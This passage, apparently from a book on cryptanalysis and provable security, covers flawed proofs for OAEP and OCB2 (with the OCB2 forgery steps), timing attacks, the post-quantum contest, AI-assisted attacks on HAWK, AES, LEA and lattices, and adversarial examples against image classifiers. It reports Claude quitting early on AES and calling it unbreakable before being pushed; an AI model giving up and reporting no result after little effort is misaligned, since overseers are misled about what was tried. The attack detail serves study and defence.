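operations. The problem has a security level of 128 bits, but the proof guarantees only 98 for the scheme. Nobody need know of an attack that takes 2^98 operations, and there may not be one. The proof simply doesn't exclude it. To get a guarantee of 128 bits, the designer must use a problem with a level of 158 bits, which means longer keys and slower computers. A reduction that loses little is called tight, and one that loses a lot is called loose.

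### The gap in the OAEP proof

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, the padding method that replaced the one Bleichenbacher attacked. It was as fast as older methods, came with a security proof, and became the industry standard for RSA encryption.

The sender picks a random number r and uses two hash functions, G and H. He adds a run of zeros to the message and computes

s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r)
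t = r ⊕ H(s),

where ⊕ stands for XOR. He then joins s and t into one long number and enciphers it with RSA. The receiver reverses RSA, recovers r as t ⊕ H(s), removes the mask G(r) from s, and rejects the result unless the zeros are there.

Bellare and Rogaway argued that nobody could produce a valid ciphertext without first computing G(r) and H(s), because otherwise the zeros would appear only by luck. The reduction relies on this because it must answer the attacker's decryption requests without the private key. It records every hash the attacker computes and uses the record to work out the message in any valid ciphertext he submits. If the record lacks the necessary hashes, the reduction can safely reject the ciphertext.

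Shoup noticed in 2000 that this argument fails once the attacker has received the target ciphertext, because the referee computed a value of G in making it. Call the values inside the target s\*, t\* and r\*. Suppose that the attacker can produce a new ciphertext in which s is s\* with some message bits flipped, and

t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s).

The receiver computes t ⊕ H(s), recovers r\* again, and removes the old mask G(r\*). The zeros are intact, so he accepts, and the attacker gets back the secret message with the known bits flipped. Because the attacker never computed G(r\*) himself, the reduction finds no record of it and rejects a ciphertext that a real receiver would accept.

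To do this in practice, the attacker must alter s and t while they are inside the trapdoor function. Shoup described a hypothetical function that would allow this, because it leaves s readable and lets anyone XOR a chosen number into the hidden t. He could not show that such a function exists, but he proved that the usual kind of reduction, which uses the function and the attacker only as black boxes, could not establish the security of OAEP in general. The 1994 proof was valid only for attacks no stronger than lunchtime attacks, though most cryptographers had believed for about six years that it covered stronger ones.

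Shoup stressed that he had not found an attack on OAEP with RSA, and he proved that combination secure when the public exponent is 3. His proof uses an algorithm by Coppersmith, who had seen it as a reason to avoid that exponent. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then extended the result to every exponent in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They observed that an attacker who has not computed H(s\*) knows nothing about r\*, so a successful attacker must have computed it, and s\* must be in the record. With RSA, s\* is more than half of the hidden number, and the solver gets enough information to calculate the rest by running the attacker again on a related ciphertext. With a different trapdoor function, s might be easy to find, and then the proof would not apply.

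The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee. The solver needs the attacker to succeed twice, so its chance of success is roughly a quarter of the square of the attacker's advantage. An advantage of one in a thousand becomes one chance in four million. The solver must also compare pairs of recorded hashes, so its running time grows with the square of their number. Suppose the attacker computes each hash function 2^60 times. For a 1,024-bit modulus, a common size in 2001, the solver would need more than 2^150 operations, whereas the best known factoring method takes roughly 2^80. A solver that slow could exist even if RSA is as hard to break as people believe, so the theorem doesn't rule out the attacker. On the same figures, it rules out only attackers who compute fewer than about twenty million hashes, a number that a laptop can compute in seconds.

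Shoup had said that the earlier, faster reductions gave no truly meaningful guarantee for 1,024-bit RSA, and he judged this one even less meaningful for typical key sizes. Fujisaki and colleagues concluded that users could still trust RSA-OAEP, but acknowledged that the reduction was less efficient than the original. The trust is reasonable, but for keys of that size it comes mostly from the absence of attacks. The theorem does show that the design has no structural flaw that would survive a large enough increase in key length.

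### OCB2, a standard with a faulty proof

OAEP turned out to be safe with RSA even though its first proof was wrong. OCB2's proof was also wrong, and OCB2 itself was insecure. It is an authenticated encryption mode, a way of using a block cipher such as AES both to hide a message and to attach a tag that reveals tampering. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. According to the proof, an attacker's chance of forging a message was at most about σ²/2^128, where σ is the number of blocks the cipher has processed. After four billion blocks, that would be about one in 2^64.

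In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* how to forge a message with certainty after seeing a single encryption, using almost no computation. OCB2 disguises the inputs to the block cipher E with masks, which are multiples of one secret block L in an arithmetic where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let λ be the block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block in bits.

1. The attacker has the sender encipher two blocks. The first is λ and the second, M, can be anything. The sender transmits C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ) and C₂ = M ⊕ P, where P = E(4L ⊕ λ). He also sends a tag, which the attacker ignores.
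2. The attacker knows M, so he computes P = M ⊕ C₂.
3. He sends the receiver a ciphertext of one block, C₁ ⊕ λ, with P as its tag.
4. The receiver treats this block as the last one of a message, which OCB2 handles differently from the others. He computes E(2L ⊕ λ) and XORs it with the block. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the message 2L ⊕ λ.
5. To check the tag, he computes E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ λ). This equals E(4L ⊕ λ), which is P, so he accepts the forgery.

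Rogaway had first proved that XEX\*, a component that combines the block cipher with its masks, was secure. He then proved that OCB2 would be secure if an ideal version replaced XEX\*. But the first proof held only for attackers who obeyed rules restricting how they mixed XEX\*'s two modes, one for most blocks and the other for the last. In the forgery game an attacker can make the receiver handle a block in the wrong mode, as step 4 does, so the first proof did not cover attackers who do this.

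An attacker who sees the receiver's decryption of a forged message can learn the mask L, and Inoue and Minematsu used this to forge messages of their choice. Within weeks, Iwata (2018) built on their work and a report by Bertram Poettering in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, which showed how to read enciphered messages as well. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying". Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards.

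The error did not affect the first and third versions of OCB, and Inoue and Minematsu could fix the second by handling the last block in the same way as the others. The general approach to the proof, which many later designers had copied, was therefore sound. But the error had gone unnoticed for fourteen years, even though specialists had studied the scheme extensively. Inoue and Minematsu attribute the general belief in OCB2's security to its proofs, which may have given analysts less reason to try simple attacks.

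### Timing attacks

A correct proof covers only what the game lets the attacker do. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the referee returns the deciphered message and nothing else. With a real computer, an attacker may also be able to measure how long deciphering takes, which the proof does not cover.

In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could find an RSA private key by measuring how long decryption takes. A typical decryption program works through the bits of the secret exponent, squaring a number for each bit and doing an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers involved.

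An attacker who knows the first few bits of the exponent can find the rest by timing the program on many known ciphertexts. For each ciphertext, he calculates the program's intermediate values and predicts whether the next multiplication would be slow. If the next bit is 1, the program does that multiplication, and the ciphertexts for which he predicted a slow one take longer on average. If the bit is 0, the program skips it, and his predictions don't correlate with the times. He then repeats the process for the next bit, so each extra bit of key makes the attack only a little longer.

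Kocher suggested a defence that uses the malleability of RSA. The owner multiplies the incoming ciphertext by the encryption of a fresh random number, deciphers the product, and divides the result by the random number. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the program is multiplying, so he cannot make his predictions.

Timing attacks do not refute any proof, and no proof of the usual kind would have prevented them. The same is true of an attack that James Manger presented in 2001, at the conference where Shoup discussed the OAEP proof. Under the OAEP standard, deciphering could fail because the deciphered number was too large or because the padding was wrong. In the game, the attacker learns only that the referee has rejected the ciphertext. If a server's error messages or timing let him tell the two failures apart, he could recover a message with about a thousand chosen ciphertexts.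 Bleichenbacher had needed about a million against the older padding. OAEP's security therefore still depended on programmers making every rejection look the same.

### Random oracles and the Fiat-Shamir attacks

Even the corrected proof for OAEP treats the hash functions G and H as random oracles, which they are not. A random oracle is an imaginary table that gives an independent random answer to each new input, and that everyone, including the attacker, must consult. A real hash function is a short public program. Bellare and Rogaway proposed the model in 1993 because it let them prove the security of fast schemes, when schemes with proofs in the ordinary model were too slow to use.

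In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. They took a sound signature scheme and added a trap. Before signing a message, the signer checks whether the message is a program that gives the same answers as the hash function, and reveals the private key if it is. Nobody can write a short program that predicts a random oracle's answers, so the trap does no harm in the model. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message and receive the key.

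No one would build such a scheme, and the three disagreed about how much their result mattered. Shoup, who cited it, still thought that designing for a proof in the model was good engineering when the alternatives were impractical. For decades, every known counterexample was artificial in this way.

The most vulnerable use of the model is the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. It applies to proofs in which one computer, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that it has carried out a long computation correctly. The verifier asks random questions that a false claim would almost certainly fail, so it does not have to repeat the computation. For example, two different polynomials of degree ten agree at no more than ten points. If the verifier compares them at one random point out of a million, a false claim survives at most ten times in a million.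 A prover that knew the point beforehand could easily construct a false polynomial that matched the true one there.

Fiat and Shamir removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover hashes everything he has sent so far and uses the digest in place of the verifier's next question. He can't choose a question that suits a false claim, because any change to the claim changes the digest. The resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check, which makes the method useful for blockchains.

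Programmers have sometimes implemented the Fiat-Shamir transformation wrongly. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that such errors allowed users to forge proofs in several proof systems. A typical mistake, which careful programmers can avoid, was to leave some public value out of the hash, so that a dishonest prover could choose the value after seeing the challenge.

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a popular kind of proof system based on a protocol called GKR. Their attack works even when the programmers make no mistake, and whatever hash function the system uses. The attacker chooses the computation to be proved and includes the hash function in it. The computation can then work out which point the verifier will test and produce a false result that is correct at that point. They also showed that, for any honest program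 and any false output, an attacker can write a second program that computes exactly the same thing but has a proof of the false output that the verifier will accept. Anyone deciding whether to trust a program's proofs therefore has to inspect how the program is written as well as what it computes.

Cryptographers disagree about how dangerous the attack is in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), found the result exciting in theory but "highly contrived", and did not expect it to lead to attacks on real systems. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use it to steal money. The danger depends largely on whether an attacker can supply the program to be proved, so a service that proves only programs written by its own staff is at little risk. Canetti, whose 1998 counterexample nobody would have built in practice, suggested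 that it might be time to revise other results that cryptographers think they have proven.

### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes had already criticized the field in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they circulated in 2004. They objected to the name because outsiders hear "proof" and assume that nobody can break the scheme. They cited OAEP as evidence that even specialists did not read the proofs carefully, and complained that designers would publish a loose reduction and then recommend key sizes as though it were tight. But they defended the random oracle model, arguing that if only absurd schemes failed despite a proof in the model, that was a reason for confidence.

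Goldreich replied in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, saying it felt ridiculous to have to answer such claims. In his view, a theorem is not at fault if people read more into it than it states. He credited exact definitions and proofs with turning cryptography from a craft into a science, and thought Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood the purpose of theoretical research. He did not defend random oracles. He thought a proof about an imaginary table might serve as a first test of a design, but did not prove anything about a real scheme.

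Koblitz and Menezes were right about the checking of proofs, and OCB2 is a worse failure than any they could cite in 2004. They were also right about loose reductions, as the figures for RSA-OAEP show. The 2025 attack counts against their view of random oracles, because it defeats a system that people used. Goldreich better explained what proofs are for, and the way the proofs failed supports him. Shoup could identify the exact hash value that Bellare and Rogaway had overlooked, and Inoue and Minematsu could identify the rule that OCB2 broke and restore the proof by changing one step.

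Even with a correct proof, a designer must persuade users that the security definition covers what attackers can do, that the underlying problem is hard, and that the program leaks no other information. Critics can examine each claim separately, because the designer has to state the first two to write the proof, and the proof makes clear what the program must hide. The specialists who distrusted the Merkle-Hellman knapsack had no such list of claims to check, and they worried about the wrong weakness.

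## The post-quantum contest and cryptanalysis by AI, 2016 to 2026

A security proof loses its value if somebody solves the problem it depends on. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. Such a machine uses quantum mechanics to do some calculations very quickly. Shor's method would also break the key exchange in Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, but an eavesdropper can record messages now and decipher them when one exists. In December 2016, NIST therefore asked designers for public-key schemes that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

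NIST ran the search as an open contest, as it had for AES. The new contest attracted several times as many designs as the AES contest, so it gives the best available measure of how often new schemes fail.

### How many submissions failed

NIST received 82 submissions by the deadline in November 2017 and accepted 69 as complete. Analysts broke several within weeks. NIST kept 26 schemes for a second round in January 2019 and 15 for a third in July 2020. In July 2022 it chose Kyber, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and the signature schemes Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. Kyber and Dilithium became the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA in August 2024. In March 2025 NIST added HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

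These numbers alone are a poor measure of security, because some teams merged their designs and NIST dropped others for being slow or bulky. In *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), Bernstein counted a submission as broken if its smallest proposed version had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128. By that standard, analysts had broken 48 per cent of the 69 submissions. They had broken 25 per cent of those still unbroken at the end of the first round, and 36 per cent of those NIST chose for the second.

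Surprisingly, NIST's choices did worse than the average survivor of the first round. NIST may have favoured fast, compact schemes with less margin for error, or analysts may have concentrated on schemes that could still become standards. Bernstein warns that the real failure rates could be much higher than the known ones. He had helped to design several submissions and had criticised the choice of Kyber, so he was not a neutral observer. His definition of failure is also strict and includes some schemes that longer keys could have saved. Even so, a scheme that had survived about a year of public attack had roughly a one in four chance of failing within the next few years.

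### Rainbow and SIKE

Two schemes failed after NIST had kept them in the contest for more than four years. Rainbow, a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, was a finalist. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations. To sign a message, the owner finds values for the unknowns that make the equations produce the message's digest, and anyone can check the signature by substituting those values. Solving such equations is NP-hard in general, but the owner knows a secret family of inputs for which every equation gives zero, and anyone who knows this family can solve the equations easily.

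In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), the Belgian cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to find one of these inputs. The smallest version in the second round had 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns, over a number system with only 16 elements. The attack picks an input at random and derives 64 linear equations from it. Because of how Rainbow arranges its secret inputs in layers, some secret input satisfies these linear equations for about one random choice in 16. The linear equations eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, which leaves 32, few enough for a computer to solve the quadratic equations. The rest of the key then follows quickly. On average the attack took 53 hours on a laptop. It exploits the layers, which Ding and Schmidt had added to make an older scheme called oil and vinegar more efficient, so it did not break the older scheme.

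SIKE began as a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. The private key is a path through a network of elliptic curves, and the public key includes the curve where the path ends. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the path from its two ends alone. But to arrive at the same key, the two correspondents must each also publish where their path sends certain points on the starting curve. In 2017 Christophe Petit warned that publishing these points could weaken the scheme, though his attack worked only on unusual versions of it.

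On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE to a fourth round for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that used the extra points. The attacker guesses the next step of the path and uses the points to construct a two-dimensional object from the curves. A theorem by Ernst Kani guarantees that the object splits into two separate curves if the guess is right, and it almost never splits otherwise. The attacker can therefore find the path one step at a time, much as Kocher found an RSA exponent one bit at a time. Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

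Rainbow went unbroken for 17 years and the idea underlying SIKE for 11. The attack on SIKE used a theorem that Kani had published in 1997, before the scheme existed, but few people knew both that part of geometry and the cryptography.

### Lattices and two mistaken breaks

Three of NIST's four choices in 2022 rely on lattices, mostly through a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker has to find secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. In a small example, there are two secret numbers, x and y, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The attacker sees that 4x + 7y is about 14 and 9x + 2y is about 2, where each figure may be off by one. The answer is x = 3 and y = 5, which make the exact figures 13 and 3. With two unknowns, the attacker can try every possibility. With hundreds, the normal method is to combine equations to eliminate unknowns,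 but this also combines the errors, which grow until they hide the answer. Geometrically, the problem is to find the lattice point closest to a given point.

In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE. The algorithm did not apply to Kyber's parameters, but it would have undermined confidence in lattice-based cryptography as a whole, because nobody had found even a subexponential quantum algorithm for the general lattice problems it claimed to solve. About a week later, reviewers found an error that Chen could not repair. According to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), the ninth step of the algorithm assumed that a wave function was periodic when it was not.

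Similarly, the security company Keyfactor lists a paper of 31 July 2026 in which an author named Simon claimed to solve another problem whose solution would have made ML-KEM and ML-DSA vulnerable to quantum computers. Three cryptographers refuted the claim on 15 August.

Neither Chen nor Simon offered a result that others could check directly, whereas Beullens, and Castryck and Decru, could show the private keys they had recovered. Reviewers still caught Chen's and Simon's errors quickly, because the claims were alarming enough that specialists dropped other work to read them. Specialists had not done the same for the proof of OCB2.

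### HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for additional signature schemes, partly because two of the three it had already chosen relied on lattices and the third produced long signatures. It accepted 40 submissions the following year. One was HAWK, a fast and compact lattice scheme, which had reached the third round of review by the summer of 2026.

HAWK's public key is in effect a disguised description of a simple lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and the private key removes the disguise. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had weakened the scheme with the help of a language model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack uses a nontrivial automorphism. An automorphism is a symmetry of a lattice, a movement that preserves distances and takes every lattice point to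 a lattice point, as a quarter turn does for a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry in a lattice like HAWK's could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether finding one was feasible.

Attackers search a lattice for short vectors in blocks, and the number of operations grows exponentially with block size. HAWK's designers confirmed that the symmetry roughly halves the block size needed to find the private key. For HAWK-256, a small version they had published as a challenge, the estimated number of operations fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and the larger versions meant for use remain impractical to break. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then have lost most of its advantage over its rivals.

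The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, reading the literature and running computations. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on keeping notes and choosing software. One copy of the model considered the decisive idea and rejected it as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work.

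Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum says the withdrawal came 17 hours after publication, but notes that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

The American cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Two rounds of review had therefore missed an attack that specialists already knew enough to find.

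### Seven rounds of AES and the cost of checking

Anthropic's other main result concerned AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. Cryptanalysts had attacked this version for years with a meet-in-the-middle method, in which the attacker computes a large table in advance, works from the ciphertext towards the middle of the cipher, and looks for a match in the table. In one stage of the best earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look each one up. Mythos constructed a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. Each fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall.

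The attack still requires 2^105 chosen plaintexts and, by Green's figures, 2^89 cipher operations, so nobody can carry it out even against seven rounds. Green considers it a modest improvement on work from 2013. He says even the speed-up is uncertain, because working out every detail could reveal overlooked work.

Mythos developed the basic attack in about a week with very little human guidance. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone could run the code against the challenge version and see whether it recovered the key.

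Green concludes from such cases that verification is now the bottleneck. He thinks models can produce real results but are much better at producing convincing false ones, so using them increases the need for human attention. He also expects human checking to slow progress for some time, except where the result is an attack that can be run or a simple object that a computer can test. Anthropic likewise predicts that academic cryptographers will soon struggle to keep up with the number of results, as software maintainers already do with bug reports.

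Anthropic's follow-up work shows how much easier it is to trust an attack that researchers can run. LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers had not yet worked out all its limits, but they could choose a random key and watch the program recover it, so they were much more confident in this attack than in the one on AES.

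### Attacks that check themselves

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, designed their method to make attacks easier to verify. They found that when language models work out computationally demanding attacks on paper, the models miscount the attacker's free choices or leave out some of the work required, and people then have to audit pages of algebra to find the mistakes. The team therefore makes the models start with a version of the cipher weak enough to break on the available computers. If the program produces a collision, the underlying theory is probably sound, and the models can build on it to attack stronger versions.

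They also use some copies of the model as referees. A referee receives the specification and the final claim but none of the discussion that led to it, and must rebuild the check from scratch without using the other models' code.

In November 2026 the team reported 13 results for which the models had done all the derivations and programming. People mainly set targets, supplied computers and occasionally suggested another way to look at a problem. The models cost less than $1,000 to run, not counting the computing power for the attacks. Twenty-five witnesses support the results.

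One result is a collision for six-round Keccak, a public challenge open since 2011. The team found it with about 2^49.5 evaluations, compared with about 2^80 for a search that ignores the function's structure. Another result concerns a hash function built from AES that uses the previous digest as the key to encipher the next piece of the message. If the attacker may also choose the starting value, a laptop can find a collision for seven rounds in about nine seconds. The best previous attack required 2^56 operations. The new attack does not help anyone read messages enciphered with AES, because it depends on controlling the key.

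The witnesses prove less than the number of results might suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two of the 13 are for versions of Keccak with different internal constants from those in the official challenges. They also argue, reasonably, that a successful attack on a small version makes the derivation for the next version more trustworthy, but people still have to check that derivation.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

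On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that an unreleased version of Claude had produced. Rumours that an AI laboratory had broken the encryption used across the internet had been spreading for days. The company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the American government on 16 November. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such findings, and that the group published a statement on the same day as the papers.

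The paper that caused the most concern describes a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients. To save space and time, ML-KEM derives a block of 256 equations from one set of coefficients. With four equations instead of 256, the first would have coefficients (a, b, c, d) and the others would have (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a). The number of equations in a block is the degree, n. ML-KEM combines several blocks, and the number of blocks is the rank, k, which is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version.

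Cryptographers knew that this regularity might help an attacker. Kyber's designers had written in their security analysis, which the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted in June, that the best known attacks on their version of LWE made no use of the structure. Anthropic's algorithm does use it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

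n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial in n, but far more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected.

Such an attack can be an important discovery and still be useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that older attacks take 2^(n/2) operations and that, for some fixed rank, the new one takes n^(16 × log₂ n).

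| Degree n | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

The new attack is better only for the largest degree in the table, where neither attack is feasible. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a degree of 256. CIRG says that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of these standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits needed, but CIRG's figure counts operations. The older attacks need far fewer operations but are still well beyond practical reach.

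The standards' stronger versions are also harder to attack this way, because they keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank, and the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. Before he had seen the papers, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider the structured problems hard for quantum computers. After they came out, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, calling the dependence on rank the most important new information and saying that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that dependence.

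CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They use a result from OpenAI that refuted a widely held assumption about the difficulty of certain logical problems. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives a running time of roughly 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)) for schemes of ML-KEM's type, where n is now the total number of unknowns. The double logarithm is about 1.8 for 512 unknowns and only 2.6 for a million, so here too the theoretical improvement grows slowly with n.

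Anthropic reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured schemes. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why NIST did not avoid the structure and accept longer keys, and says he never got a fully convincing answer. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that NIST passed over, has public keys about twelve times as long as ML-KEM's.

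Nobody has recommended that users abandon the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises them to do nothing for now, because changing keys or ciphers in a hurry makes a damaging mistake more likely. CIRG recommends that organisations continue to adopt the new standards, choose the highest security level that is practical for them, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. Many organisations already combine schemes in this way. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of browser traffic to the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether they will be able to make it use fewer computing resources than the older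 attacks.

### What has been checked

Nobody has a quantum computer that could run the algorithm, so nobody can test whether it works by running it. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This should rule out the kind of mistake Chen made, since Lean would not accept a proof that depended on a false claim about a wave function. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. If that statement left out the time one step takes, for example, the proof could be correct and the algorithm still slower than the paper says. According to Martin, when the papers came out, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, and no independent mathematicians had checked the proofs.

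CIRG's members had seen the results two weeks earlier, and some had presumably studied them closely, but they called their statement an initial assessment. They used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need. Three independent researchers told NPR anonymously that the attack was possible in theory but completely impractical. The claim that the attack poses no present danger is well supported, because several specialists made it and it has an enormous margin for error. The claim that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time is probably right, but in early December it rested on Lean and on AI models' reading of the papers, and no person had fully checked it.

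### Years of review and scarce attention

The years of expert review that designers often cite in defense of a scheme matter less than how many capable people spent time on it and what they tried. HAWK had survived about two years of review, and the attack took 60 hours. Green argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, including older ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the best analysts have spent decades on a few standards such as AES and SHA-3, leaving many lightweight ciphers and post-quantum candidates with little scrutiny.

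The AI results give some support to this explanation. Specialists had attacked AES for more than two decades, and Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds a few hundred times faster, but that attack is still hopelessly impractical. LEA has been studied less, and Mythos turned an impractical attack on 13 rounds into one that takes less than an hour. HAWK is a weaker comparison, because public-key schemes need a hidden mathematical structure that an attacker may find, while designers of ordinary ciphers are free to avoid such structure. Keccak fits the explanation less well. It had been a prominent target since the SHA-3 contest and had a public list of challenges, yet the models found a practical collision that people had missed for 15 years.

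Models can supply some of the missing attention, and their failure to break a scheme after serious attempts is evidence in its favour. CIRG treats Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence of their security. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more is people trying to break it with the best AI models.

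A model's failure to break a cipher is stronger evidence of security the more seriously the model tried. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Claude stopped early and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied block cipher. It found the faster attack only after researchers had told it several times to look for something new. Liu and colleagues encountered the same behaviour, which they call "authority hallucination". A model reads that an approach is blocked and gives up, although the published obstacle applies only to one version of the approach. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it could have reported that a powerful model had examined AES and found no improvement. CIRG has asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each.

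## A breaking culture in machine learning, 2013 to 2026

Image recognition is a test of whether a field can mature by breaking its own proposals. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. They have published thousands of papers on the problem, many proposing defences that others soon broke. They started with an exact attack model, which alignment researchers do not have.

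### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels most of a large set of example pictures correctly, without anyone writing its rules by hand.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, usually too slight for people to notice, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

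Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at causing errors. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still labeled about half of them correctly after noise had made them hardly readable to people. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large caused errors every time. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures. An attacker who cannot inspect a network can therefore prepare examples on one of their own.

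Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples work because many small effects add up. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose the attacker changes each one by 3 per cent of its range, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if negative. All the changes then push the total the same way, and together they have about as much effect as changing 92 values by their full range. Random changes would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his colleagues thought that deep networks behave enough like this simple classifier to share its weakness.

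### The bounded-perturbation model

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace the cat with a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. Researchers therefore usually allow him to submit any picture x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

for every pixel value i of the original picture x. He succeeds if the network mislabels x′. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, which means that each value, a whole number from 0 to 255, can move by up to eight steps. Other versions limit the overall distance instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

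A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run the best attack they have and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly. The result is only an upper limit, because a better attack may find more errors, just as a better attack may lower a cipher's security level.

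Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, calls the model's limit on the attacker very unnatural and objects that the model treats all errors as equally important. He prefers a definition suited to malicious software, where the attacker may change a file in any way as long as it still does its damage and the scanner doesn't detect it. In his group's tests, one simple insertion got 162 of 500 malicious PDF files past the scanner.

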